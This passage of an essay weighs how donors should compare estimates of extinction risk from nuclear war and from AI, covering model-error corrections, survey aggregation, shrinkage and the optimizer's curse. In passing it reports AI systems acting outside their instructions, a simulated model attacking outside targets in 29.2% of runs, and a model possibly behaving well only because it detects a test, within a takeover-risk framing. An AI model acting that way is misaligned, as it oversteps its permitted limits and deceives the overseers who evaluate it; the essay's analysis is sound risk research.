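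Nuclear and AI estimates are likely to go wrong in different ways. Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication in a minute, so nearly all the doubt about his estimate concerns the theory that capable systems will seek power and his choice of premises. Estimates of nuclear winter use well-tested physics but depend on long chains of computer models. The Los Alamos team overstated the soot in its first study, which shows that specialists can publish large model errors.

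### The particle collider case

Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, might create a strangelet. Under some theories, this hypothetical clump of matter could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. In 1999 a group of physicists used the rates at which cosmic rays collide in space and stars explode to show that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year.

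Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. Even if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the stated risk.

The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived billions of years of natural collisions, and so ignored the anthropic shadow. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and got a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. This limit was lower than the original one, so a mistake in a safety argument is only weak evidence of danger.

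Ord and colleagues then considered the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, where the main fear was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million, since 6.5 billion people were alive at the time. To stay within that limit if the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without an argument for it.

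Safety arguments for the collider usually didn't include a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no odds of a black-hole disaster, although one mentioned a figure below 10^−40 in a talk. Nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake, so even if a theory gives a probability this small, a sensible person's overall estimate of the risk would be higher.

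Adding an independent argument can make an estimate less dependent on any one model being right. The physicists who studied black holes offered three arguments. First, they argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. Second, if it did not, it would carry an electric charge, and natural black holes of the same kind would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. Third, if it lost its charge, the survival of very dense stars showed that it would grow too slowly to matter. The Earth is in danger only if all three arguments fail.

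The case that some people would survive a nuclear war also rests on more than one argument. The Los Alamos simulations suggest that little soot would reach the stratosphere. Even if they are wrong, the Rutgers group's crop models suggest that Australia could still feed its people. If the first argument had a 50% chance of failing and the second had a 1% chance, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.5%.

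### A tiny nuclear estimate

Grilo's figure shows how much doubt can change a very low estimate. The inputs here are illustrations. Suppose Grilo's calculation has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war is 1 in 100,000. The total is

0.99 × 6 in a trillion + 0.01 × 1 in 100,000 ≈ 1 in 10 million.

This adjusted estimate is about 17,000 times Grilo's. More than 99.99% of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed, so the details of Grilo's simulated wars hardly affect it.

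Ord's estimate is also one in 100,000 a year, so the calculation gives 99% weight to Grilo's figure and 1% to Ord's. A 1% chance that Grilo's model is flawed is too low, because the argument that famine would lead to extinction is weak.

The adjusted figure depends almost entirely on the two new guesses:

| Chance of a flaw | Yearly risk if flawed | Adjusted yearly risk | Multiple of Grilo's figure |
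|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 17,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 170,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion | 170 |
| 1% | 1 in 1 billion | 1.6 in 100 billion | 2.7 |

The adjustment corrects an implausibly confident number, but the result isn't robust, because two reasonable people could choose different rows and get estimates that differ by a factor of more than 60,000.

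Grilo's critics on the EA Forum made the same objection without the formula. One asked whether Grilo could make 170 billion independent predictions with that much confidence and be wrong only once. Grilo replied that the same reasoning would also cast doubt on extremely low estimates that are clearly right, such as the chance that someone will naturally grow to ten meters tall, since the human body is complicated too. The critic answered that scientists have measurements of billions of people, but none of a large nuclear war.

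The critic's argument is more convincing. A height of ten meters is impossible for several independent reasons, including the strength of bone and muscle, but no comparable set of tested laws rules out extinction after a nuclear war. Grilo also said that the 1 in a million chance of extinction after a famine was meant to allow for unknown factors. But that allowance is part of the calculation, so it can't cover mistakes in how Grilo built the calculation, such as the choice to average in past wars.

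### A middling AI estimate

The adjustment affects Carlsmith's 5% estimate differently. Suppose, again for illustration, that his argument has a 20% chance of being seriously flawed and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The adjusted estimate is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. A more skeptical reader might think the argument is 80% likely to be flawed and put the risk in that case at 0.1%, which gives 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%.

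Doubt lowers both readers' estimates because they expect less danger if Carlsmith is wrong. A third reader might think his main mistake was to leave out dangers, such as people deliberately using AI to seize power. If that reader assigns a 20% chance to a flaw and a 20% risk if there is one, the total estimate rises to 8%.

Even strong doubt about the argument can't reduce the 5% by much. The total probability is at least P(X | A) × P(A), so someone who gives the argument a 20% chance of being sound can't go below 1%. To reach one in a million this way, a reader would have to be at least 99.998% sure the argument is wrong.

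Allowing for model error therefore raises the nuclear estimate far more than it lowers the AI estimate. Over 50 years, Grilo's yearly figure comes to 3 in 10 billion, so Carlsmith's 5% is about 170 million times as high. With the adjustments above, the nuclear risk over 50 years is about 1 in 200,000, and the AI risk is roughly 8,000 times as high for the first reader and 2,000 times as high for the skeptic. The two estimates cover different outcomes, since Carlsmith also counts a permanent loss of human power that leaves people alive. But anyone who dismisses nuclear extinction because of a number like Grilo's should be much less confident about the size of the gap between the two risks.

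The adjustment makes far less difference when the starting nuclear estimate is higher, such as Ord's 1 in 1,000 per century. Adjusting survey answers takes more care than adjusting model outputs, because a superforecaster who gives a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 may already have allowed for being wrong. Applying the formula would then count the same doubt twice.

### Typical results and average results

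Someone who accepts a model's structure may still be uncertain about its inputs, which raises a related problem. Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, studied this problem in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 contest run by a grant-making fund. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a modified version of Carlsmith's chain, assuming that someone builds AI with human-level general abilities.

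| Step, given the steps above it | All 42 | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets the opportunity to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to take power from nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
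| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. More than half of the results were below 3%, but about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates preferred to summarize the results with the geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that high results affect less. It was about 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the group's average answers.

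A simpler example shows why the typical result is so low. Suppose each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 20% or 100%. The average for each step is 60%, and 0.6^6 is about 4.7%. But in a typical case three steps are at 20% and three are at 100%, so the product is 0.2^3, or only 0.8%. One low probability lowers the product, and no later step can raise it again, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

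*'Dissolving' AI Risk* concludes that the risk is probably below 3%. Several readers objected that this is the wrong number to base a decision on. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, about 25 of every 100 such situations would end in catastrophe, and a safeguard that removed the risk would prevent all 25. Bates's kind of average gives about 9%, so a donor who used it would value the safeguard at little more than a third of what it is worth.

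The objection is correct. When numbers describe different ways the world might be, the rules of probability require an ordinary average weighted by how likely each one is, and the formula of Ord and colleagues is an average of this kind. The ordinary average of Bates's 5,000 results was about 9.7%, which is the figure a donor should use if the survey answers are a fair guide. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, but for a different task, that of combining the opinions of people who have each considered all the evidence.

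Bates's method also mixes different people's answers step by step, which lowers the average. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average to about 17%. Most of the apparent reduction in risk therefore came from how Bates combined the answers.

The spread of results is still useful for deciding what to do next. In a discussion of the essay, Bates compared the situation to buying a house in a neighborhood where one electrician did dangerous work. If that electrician wired your house, it has a 50% chance of catching fire each year; otherwise, the chance is 1%. Finding out who did the wiring would be better than insuring the house as if the risk were somewhere in between. Similarly, a donor may do more good by funding research into which steps of the AI chain are likely than by acting on the average immediately.

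Nuclear models also have a gap between median and mean results. A donor who used the medians from Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model instead of the means would underestimate the risk by a factor of two or three.

The effect on Grilo's estimate is larger. Grilo took the geometric mean of 5.5 in 10 billion, from the simulated wars, and a far lower figure, from past wars. Someone who thought each approach equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average instead, which is about 2.8 in 10 billion, or 47 times Grilo's final figure. That average doesn't account for the chance that both approaches are wrong.

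### What doubt can justify

All these corrections need a value for the risk if the argument is flawed, and the formula doesn't supply one. The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Chappell disagree about how freely people may choose such values.

Their dispute began with longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Many longtermists believe that humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the risk instead stays high, preventing one catastrophe gives us only a little time before the next. Thorstad argued that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, and that this weakens the case for giving overwhelming importance to existential risk.

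Chappell replied in October 2025, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, that a high-stakes model can't be dismissed just because it is probably false. Suppose you are 99% confident in a model where preventing extinction is worth 1 unit, and 1% confident in a model where it is worth a million. The average is about 10,000 units, and nearly all of it comes from the model you think is wrong. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic has to show that every high-stakes model is extremely unlikely, or that an equally large possible harm cancels out the possible benefit.

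In December 2025 Thorstad objected that uncertainty about a claim isn't enough reason to give it a probability of 1%. People can invent endless high-stakes claims, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10^−100. Most detailed claims about the far future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict one another and so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Thorstad also warned against giving 1% to several claims in the same argument. If an argument needs five independent claims, each with a probability of 1%, the probability that all five are true is 1 in 10 billion.

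Chappell answered that his 1% was only an example, and his point was about how to average over models. He accepts that some claims deserve an extremely small probability. For example, he would dismiss a stranger who promised an astronomical reward in return for his wallet, a case philosophers call Pascal's mugging. But people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and he thinks a skeptic can't treat their own starting point as the default and require everyone else to argue against it.

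Chappell is right about the averaging, which follows from the rules of probability, but Thorstad is also right that the result is only as reliable as the probabilities that go into it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* illustrates this with a lottery with a billion players, one of them called Bob. You may have misunderstood how the lottery works, or it may be rigged. But you have no reason to think it is rigged in Bob's favor, so his chance of winning is still one in a billion. Doubt about a model raises a tiny probability only if you have some reason to expect a higher one without the model.

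Ord and colleagues faced a similar objection, that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They replied that there is no known mechanism by which dropping a pencil could do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Suppose the paper has a 90% chance of being wrong, in which case people should accept a report's estimate of one in a billion. The 10% chance that the paper is right still raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

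### Have the two risks earned their probabilities?

There is more reason to give a non-trivial probability to extinction from nuclear war than to Bob's win or the time of carols, because extinction has a known mechanism, nuclear winter. Oman, who helped to model nuclear winter, did not put the chance of extinction close to zero. The superforecasters' median of 0.074% by 2100 is about 1 in 100,000 a year, in line with the illustration above.

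But Thorstad's objection is somewhat persuasive here, because few of these people gave an argument for a particular number. Scouras's doubts about extinction and the evidence about Australia's harvests are reasons to choose a lower figure. If the yearly risk given a flaw is 1 in 10 million rather than 1 in 100,000, the adjusted risk falls by a factor of 100.

Most estimates of AI risk are high enough that a donor doesn't need to rely on a tiny probability of enormous harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point in reply to people who compare concern about AI to Pascal's mugging. The reply works only if the estimates are roughly right, which Thorstad denies. As a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, he put the overall probability of disaster at 0.00002%.

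By Chappell's reasoning, a reader who is 99% sure that Carlsmith's argument is wrong, and who sees no danger if it is wrong, should still put the risk at 1% of 5%, or 1 in 2,000. That is 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. To agree with Thorstad, a reader has to believe that Carlsmith's 5% has less than a 1 in 250,000 chance of being about right. Agreeing with Grilo on nuclear war requires even more confidence, because the reader has to give Ord's estimate less than a 1 in 1.7 million chance of being about right.

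Both skeptics could say that some claims, surely including the time of carols, deserve odds like these, but such odds are harder to defend for claims that many informed people accept after studying the evidence. For AI, newer evidence also weakens the skeptic's case. In 2021, Thorstad could ask for observations to support the idea that capable systems would act outside their instructions, and testers have since recorded such behavior many times. They have not seen a failure grow until humanity loses power, a step he gave only a 0.5% chance. A low estimate for AI now depends more heavily on that step being unlikely, just as a low estimate for nuclear extinction depends on survivors finding enough food.

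## Comparing estimates of what nuclear work and AI work achieve

A donor who has settled on a probability for each catastrophe still needs to know how much a donation would lower it. That reduction is the risk multiplied by the share of it that the work removes, so the errors in the two estimates combine. Suppose each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. If the two errors are unrelated, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 26. Estimating the risk to within a factor of 2 would lower this only to about 11.

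Nuclear specialists don't claim to know which measures work. *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, says their theories "remain untested and often untestable" (Ruhl 2023). Specialists disagree, for example, about whether a state should promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A donor can't settle this by reading more, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with a different policy.

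### Forecasts for a crisis communications network

The best numbers on what nuclear work might achieve come from the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, who also asked participants about specific policies. The most popular policy was a secure network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk to each other in a crisis, adding to the hotlines some pairs of states already have. Participants estimated the chance that states would adopt it, with and without $500 million for a nonprofit promoting it.

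| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of adoption without the money | 15% | 10% |
| Chance of adoption with the money | 25% | 18% |
| Share of the risk that the network would remove | 25% | 15% |
| Risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |

Here a catastrophe means at least 10 million deaths. Multiplying the rise in the chance of adoption, the share of the risk removed and the risk itself gives the effect of the money:

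- Experts: 10% × 25% × 5% = 0.125 percentage points
- Superforecasters: 8% × 15% × 1% = 0.012 percentage points

Spending the $500 million has a 1 in 800 chance of preventing a catastrophe by the experts' estimates, and about a 1 in 8,300 chance by the superforecasters'. The gap is tenfold because the experts put the risk about five times higher and expected the network to remove about twice as large a share of it. The experts also disagreed among themselves about the network. A quarter of them thought it would remove 10% of the risk or less, and a quarter thought it would remove 51% or more, so they would disagree widely about its value even if they agreed on the risk.

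Multiplying medians gives only a rough result, as it did with the superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's premises. Williams and colleagues calculated how many percentage points each expert thought the network would take off the risk, and the median was 0.85. Multiplying the medians instead gives 1.25. The difference is large enough to change which policy looks best. The second most popular policy was a set of "failsafe reviews," in which each nuclear-armed state would look for ways it might launch by accident or mistake.

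| Fall in risk from $500 million, in percentage points | Experts: network | Experts: reviews | Superforecasters: network | Superforecasters: reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying all the medians | 0.125 | 0.150 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Using the median fall in percentage points | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

The experts' answers favor the reviews by one method and the network by the other. A similar problem affects the value of the money. The median expert thought $500 million would multiply the chance of adopting the network by 1.4, which would raise that chance from 15% to 21% rather than to 25%.

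Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the benefit of nuclear work may come from preventing wars that kill far more than 10 million people. Their figures are also for a single $500 million grant, and a much smaller donation might achieve more per dollar or nothing at all.

### The missing AI forecasts

Nobody appears to have published a comparable forecast for AI. Such a forecast would estimate how much a given sum of money would help a policy or a line of safety research, and how much that help would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

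The closest estimate for AI work is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The second figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing models' restrictions to get dangerous help, and companies that make DNA to order screened customers and orders.

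These safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk in that scenario, a much larger share than the crisis network would. But the institute didn't ask how much money would improve the chance of adopting them. The forecast also covers only people misusing AI, so it can't help a donor judge work to keep AI systems under control.

Forecasters have estimated the chance that governments will adopt AI policies. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* covers a 2023 exercise in which many questions were about how likely a policy would be if some warning event came first. In the 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals'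 access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count as blocking an initial release because the models were already on the market, but it suggests that the odds of government action can change fast. None of these forecasts estimates how much safer a policy would make people.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study that came closer to the question. In early 2025, 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and strict rules such as mandatory audits the least. They rated how desirable and feasible each measure was, so the study doesn't provide a probability that a donor could use in a calculation.

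Estimates of what AI safety research achieves rely on assumptions. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* describes a calculator for people choosing a career. The calculator assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far removes 5% of the remaining risk, a figure from the low end of a range suggested in an EA Forum comment. If the risk is 10%, one doubling lowers it by half a percentage point. According to the post, nobody has measured this effect, and the whole field of about 1,100 researchers might be lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points or by 3.

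That hundredfold range is typical. In a talk, *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck reports that researchers who study existential risks usually say an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points of risk per $1 billion, where a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point (Clatterbuck, 2024). If twice the money had twice the effect, the crisis network would remove 25 basis points per $1 billion by the experts' median estimates and 2.4 by the superforecasters'. These figures don't show that the network is a better use of money than AI work, because they are for 10 million deaths, not an existential catastrophe.

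Better knowledge of the harm wouldn't fill this gap. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that spending at least 1% of national income a year on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even without counting future generations. But he finds that the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

### Work that backfires

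Some work may increase the risk it aims to reduce. Clatterbuck divides a project's effect into the chance that it makes any difference (e), the chance that the difference is good (q), and the sizes of the good effect (g) and the bad one (b):

expected fall in risk = e × [q × g − (1 − q) × b].

One scenario by her colleague Laura Duffy gives a project a 20% chance of affecting risk and, if it does, a 55% chance of reducing it rather than increasing it. If the effect would be 10 basis points in either direction, the project reduces risk by only 0.2 basis points on average. Raising the 55% to 95% increases that reduction ninefold, to 1.8 basis points, while lowering it to 45% makes the project harmful on average.

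None of the participants in the nuclear survey expected the crisis network to increase risk, although some doubted that states would use it and others thought states might use it to mislead each other. But about 8% of experts and 11% of superforecasters thought that ending the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch would make a catastrophe more likely, because it could slow the American response in a crisis and weaken deterrence. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their policies leaned toward restraint, and that some experts think stronger arsenals would be safer. Such experts would expect many disarmament projects to increase the risk.

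No similar survey shows how many AI experts think a given AI policy would increase the risk. Clatterbuck offers guesses, which she calls speculative. She thinks governance work and tests of AI systems are fairly safe. She considers a pause in development riskier, because less scrupulous developers might use it to get ahead, and building more capable AI agents riskier still. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions on AI development, would probably consider more AI policies risky.

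In both fields, narrow measures such as a hotline or a safety test seem less likely to backfire than attempts to change how rival states or companies behave. A donor worried about doing harm therefore has more reason to choose carefully among projects within each field than to favor one field over the other.

### How soon results would show

A harmful project does less damage if someone notices the harm early. A donor to the crisis network would know within a few years whether states had adopted it, but would probably never know whether it had prevented a war. The experts' median estimates imply a 95% chance of avoiding a nuclear catastrophe until 2045 without the network, and a 96.25% chance with it. If the network worked as the experts expect, avoiding a catastrophe would be only 1.01 times as likely as if it did nothing, so two decades without one would be little evidence that it had worked.

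Researchers can test some AI safety methods much sooner. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 29.2% of runs. If a new training method cut that rate by a quarter, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement with about 560 runs using the method and 560 without it. They could get the results in weeks and drop a method that made the model worse.

This is an advantage for AI work, but the test measures behavior in a simulation, not the risk of catastrophe. A model might behave well only because it detects the test, and a method that works on this year's model might fail on the next. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to judge such work, rates randomized trials of its effect on the risk itself as impossible and recommends estimating intermediate results. AI research has more measurable intermediate results than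 nuclear work, but researchers still have to argue that these results bear on the risk of catastrophe.

Early success can also fade. Clatterbuck reports that a project's value depends heavily on how long its effects last, so a law that Congress repeals after five years is worth much less than one that lasts a century. Arms control agreements can also lapse.

### The optimizer's curse

The estimates for both fields are therefore noisy, and picking the option with the higher estimate creates a further problem. An option can have the higher estimate because it is better or because someone has overestimated it. On average, the chosen option will be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

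The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* repeats their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. The disappointment shrinks if the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, give these results:

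| Gap between the options' true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave the disappointment at a gap of 1 as only 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, which a reader noticed. Ord and colleagues warned about calculation errors like this one.

The curse is worse for an option with a noisier estimate. Suppose nuclear work and AI work are equally good, and a donor estimates the value of each in powers of ten, with a typical error of 0.5 for nuclear work and 1.5 for AI work. The donor will pick each about half the time. On average, the estimate for the option picked will be too high by 0.13 powers of ten (a factor of 1.3) when the donor picks nuclear work, and by 1.14 powers of ten (a factor of 14) when the donor picks AI work.

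### Karnofsky's case for shrinkage

Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate before choosing. The donor starts with a prior, which describes how good such options usually are, and moves each estimate toward it. This adjustment, which statisticians call shrinkage, is larger for noisier estimates.

GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) applied the idea to charitable giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell to find effective charities, argued against choosing what to fund by multiplying a series of rough guesses and picking the highest result. He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled such cases by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each with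 the average rating of 3.66. The same rule would give the new restaurant 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

For charities, Karnofsky used a more general formula, which he had asked Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, to work out. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and spread τ, and the estimate x has a typical error of σ, then

adjusted estimate = (m/τ² + x/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

If the prior has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, this simplifies to x / (1 + σ²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5, while the same estimate with an error of 10 becomes about 0.1. Karnofsky concluded that donors should generally prefer good evidence of a large benefit to weak evidence of an enormous one. His conclusion seems to favor nuclear work if its estimates are more reliable than those for AI work.

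### A worked example in powers of ten

Estimates of what a donation achieves often differ by factors of 10 or 100, so it makes sense to apply the formula on a scale of powers of ten, where 0 means 1 unit of good per dollar, 1 means 10 units and 2 means 100. As an illustration, suppose the prior for both kinds of work has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, so that about two-thirds of projects achieve between 0.1 and 10 units per dollar. Suppose also that the donor estimates nuclear work at 1 with an error of 0.5, and AI work at 2 with an error of 1.5.

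| | Nuclear work | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, in units of good | 10 | 100 |
| Adjusted estimate, in powers of ten | 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.80 | 2 / (1 + 2.25) = 0.62 |
| Remaining spread, in powers of ten | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Adjusted median, in units of good | 6 | 4 |
| Adjusted mean, in units of good | 11 | 26 |

Before shrinkage, AI work looks ten times as good as nuclear work. Shrinkage lowers the estimate for AI work so much that nuclear work has the higher median and a 58% chance of being the better choice, but the mean for AI work is still more than twice as high.

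The medians and means disagree because the bell curve is symmetrical only in powers of ten. One power of ten above 4 is 40, a gain of 36 units, while one power of ten below is 0.4, a loss of less than 4. A wider spread therefore raises the mean without changing the median. For a remaining spread s,

mean = median × 10^(1.15 × s²).

This multiplies the nuclear median by 1.7 and the AI median by 6.3. AI work has about a 5% chance of achieving more than 100 units per dollar, and those outcomes account for 60% of its mean.

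A donor who wants to do the most good on average should compare the means, for the same reason that favors the ordinary average of Bates's AI results. But the AI mean depends heavily on how likely the very best results are, and nobody has observed any such results. It also leaves out the chance that AI work does net harm, because a bell curve in powers of ten can't go below zero. Toby Ord raised this problem in a comment on Karnofsky's post, noting that some health programs do net harm. If AI work had a 30% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good, its mean would drop from 26 to about 10, slightly below the mean for nuclear work if nuclear work carried no such risk.

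### The choice of prior

The result also depends on the prior. Under a narrow prior, which reflects a belief that most projects are about equally good, a very high estimate is probably a mistake. Such an estimate is easier to believe under a wide prior.

| Spread of the prior, in powers of ten | Nuclear median | AI median | Nuclear mean | AI mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
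| 1 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 11 | 26 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 19 | 16 | 867 |

At a spread of 0.5, nuclear work has the higher mean and median. AI work overtakes it on the mean at a spread of about 0.73 and on the median at about 1.3, so it leads on both at a spread of 2. The comparison also assumes the same prior for both fields. If the donor expected AI projects to be ten times less effective to begin with, and kept a spread of 1, the AI mean would fall to about 5.

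The right prior is hard to find because it requires a reference class. Karnofsky asked whether a charity that treats parasitic worms belongs with other such charities, with all health charities or with charities in general, and he had no figures for any of these groups. David Barry, a commenter, showed how much the prior depends on the assumed spread in charities' effectiveness. He took an estimate that one kind of program saves a life for $100, and assumed that this placed it in the top 5%. The typical charity then needs about $4,500 to save a life if the effectiveness of most charities varies by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if it varies by a factor of 10.

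A company that runs many experiments can calculate a prior from its records of how large their effects usually are. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) describes a method that uses shrinkage to correct the results of the best-looking experiments at the technology company Meta. There is no such record of past results for preventing nuclear war or AI catastrophe.

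A former GiveWell analyst therefore argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that shrinkage can't make estimates like these reliable, because a donor who knows almost nothing about a field has no prior for it, and inventing one only makes guesswork look scientific. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought people could rarely do the calculation explicitly, and preferred to state his intuition openly and let others criticize it.

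The objection shows that the adjusted figures aren't robust. But a donor who takes the original estimates at face value is in effect using an extremely wide prior. Few people who have compared real projects would accept that prior, because it implies that 100-fold or 10,000-fold differences between projects are not unusual.

The shape of the prior matters too, especially for very large claims. Suppose a project is claimed to be worth X, with a typical error of X. On an ordinary scale, with a prior spread of 1, Karnofsky's formula gives X / (X² + 1), which reduces a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. In the comments, Ord accepted the general method but denied that a bell curve was right for such cases, even in powers of ten. A prior that gives more weight to extreme values would leave some chance that a huge claim is true, much as Chappell's averaging over models does.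 Using such a prior in the worked example would probably help AI work more than nuclear work, because the AI estimate is higher and noisier.

### The value of better evidence

The donor could also pay for research before choosing. In the worked example with a prior spread of 1, a donor who picks the option with the higher mean would fund AI work and expect 26 units of good per dollar. Suppose a study could reveal exactly how much good AI work does. There is a 31% chance that the answer would be above 11, the mean for nuclear work, in which case the donor would still fund AI work. Otherwise the donor would switch to nuclear work. On average, the donor would achieve about 31 units per dollar instead of 26, and so could spend up to 17% of the budget on the study without achieving less good overall.

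A study that revealed the exact value of nuclear work would add only 1.7 units per dollar, compared with 5.4 for the AI study. Improving the weaker estimate is therefore worth about three times as much in this example, partly because the AI study is much more likely to change the donor's mind.

Real studies are less conclusive than this imaginary one. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues followed forecasters' reactions to a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The trial gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three main tasks. About 5% of those with AI models succeeded, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% with only the internet.

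After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together, though this may be partly because participants had also seen each other's answers. The trial used mid-2025 models, which are far behind today's. Forecasters said that if a later trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

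Evidence about loss of control may change minds more slowly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that one of the best questions the Forecasting Research Institute's two opposing camps found would close the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 point. That question was about the size of the risk. A donor could learn more from research on how much the work helps, since people have hardly begun to collect even expert opinion on that.

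A survey like the nuclear one, but of AI experts, would be a cheap start. The 110 nuclear experts spent a little over 1,300 hours in total on their answers. At $500 an hour, that time would cost about $650,000, or roughly 0.1% of the $500 million grant they were asked to consider. The survey would still produce only opinions, but a donor could at least see whether AI experts disagree about a policy's effect by a factor of 10, as the two nuclear groups did, or by a factor of 1,000.

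## What ambiguity aversion recommends

A donor can allow for faulty models and noisy estimates and still not know what probability to give an AI catastrophe. Someone who maximizes expected value would average over the possible probabilities and treat the result like any other probability. Many people would rather act on odds they know. If nuclear odds are better known, that preference may favor nuclear work, depending on whether the donor wants to be sure about how the world turns out or about how much good their own donation does.

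### Ellsberg's urns

The modern study of ambiguity aversion began with Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who advised the US government on nuclear deterrence. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns with 100 balls each. One has 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other has black and red balls in unknown proportions. You choose an urn, bet on a color, and win $100 if you draw a ball of that color.

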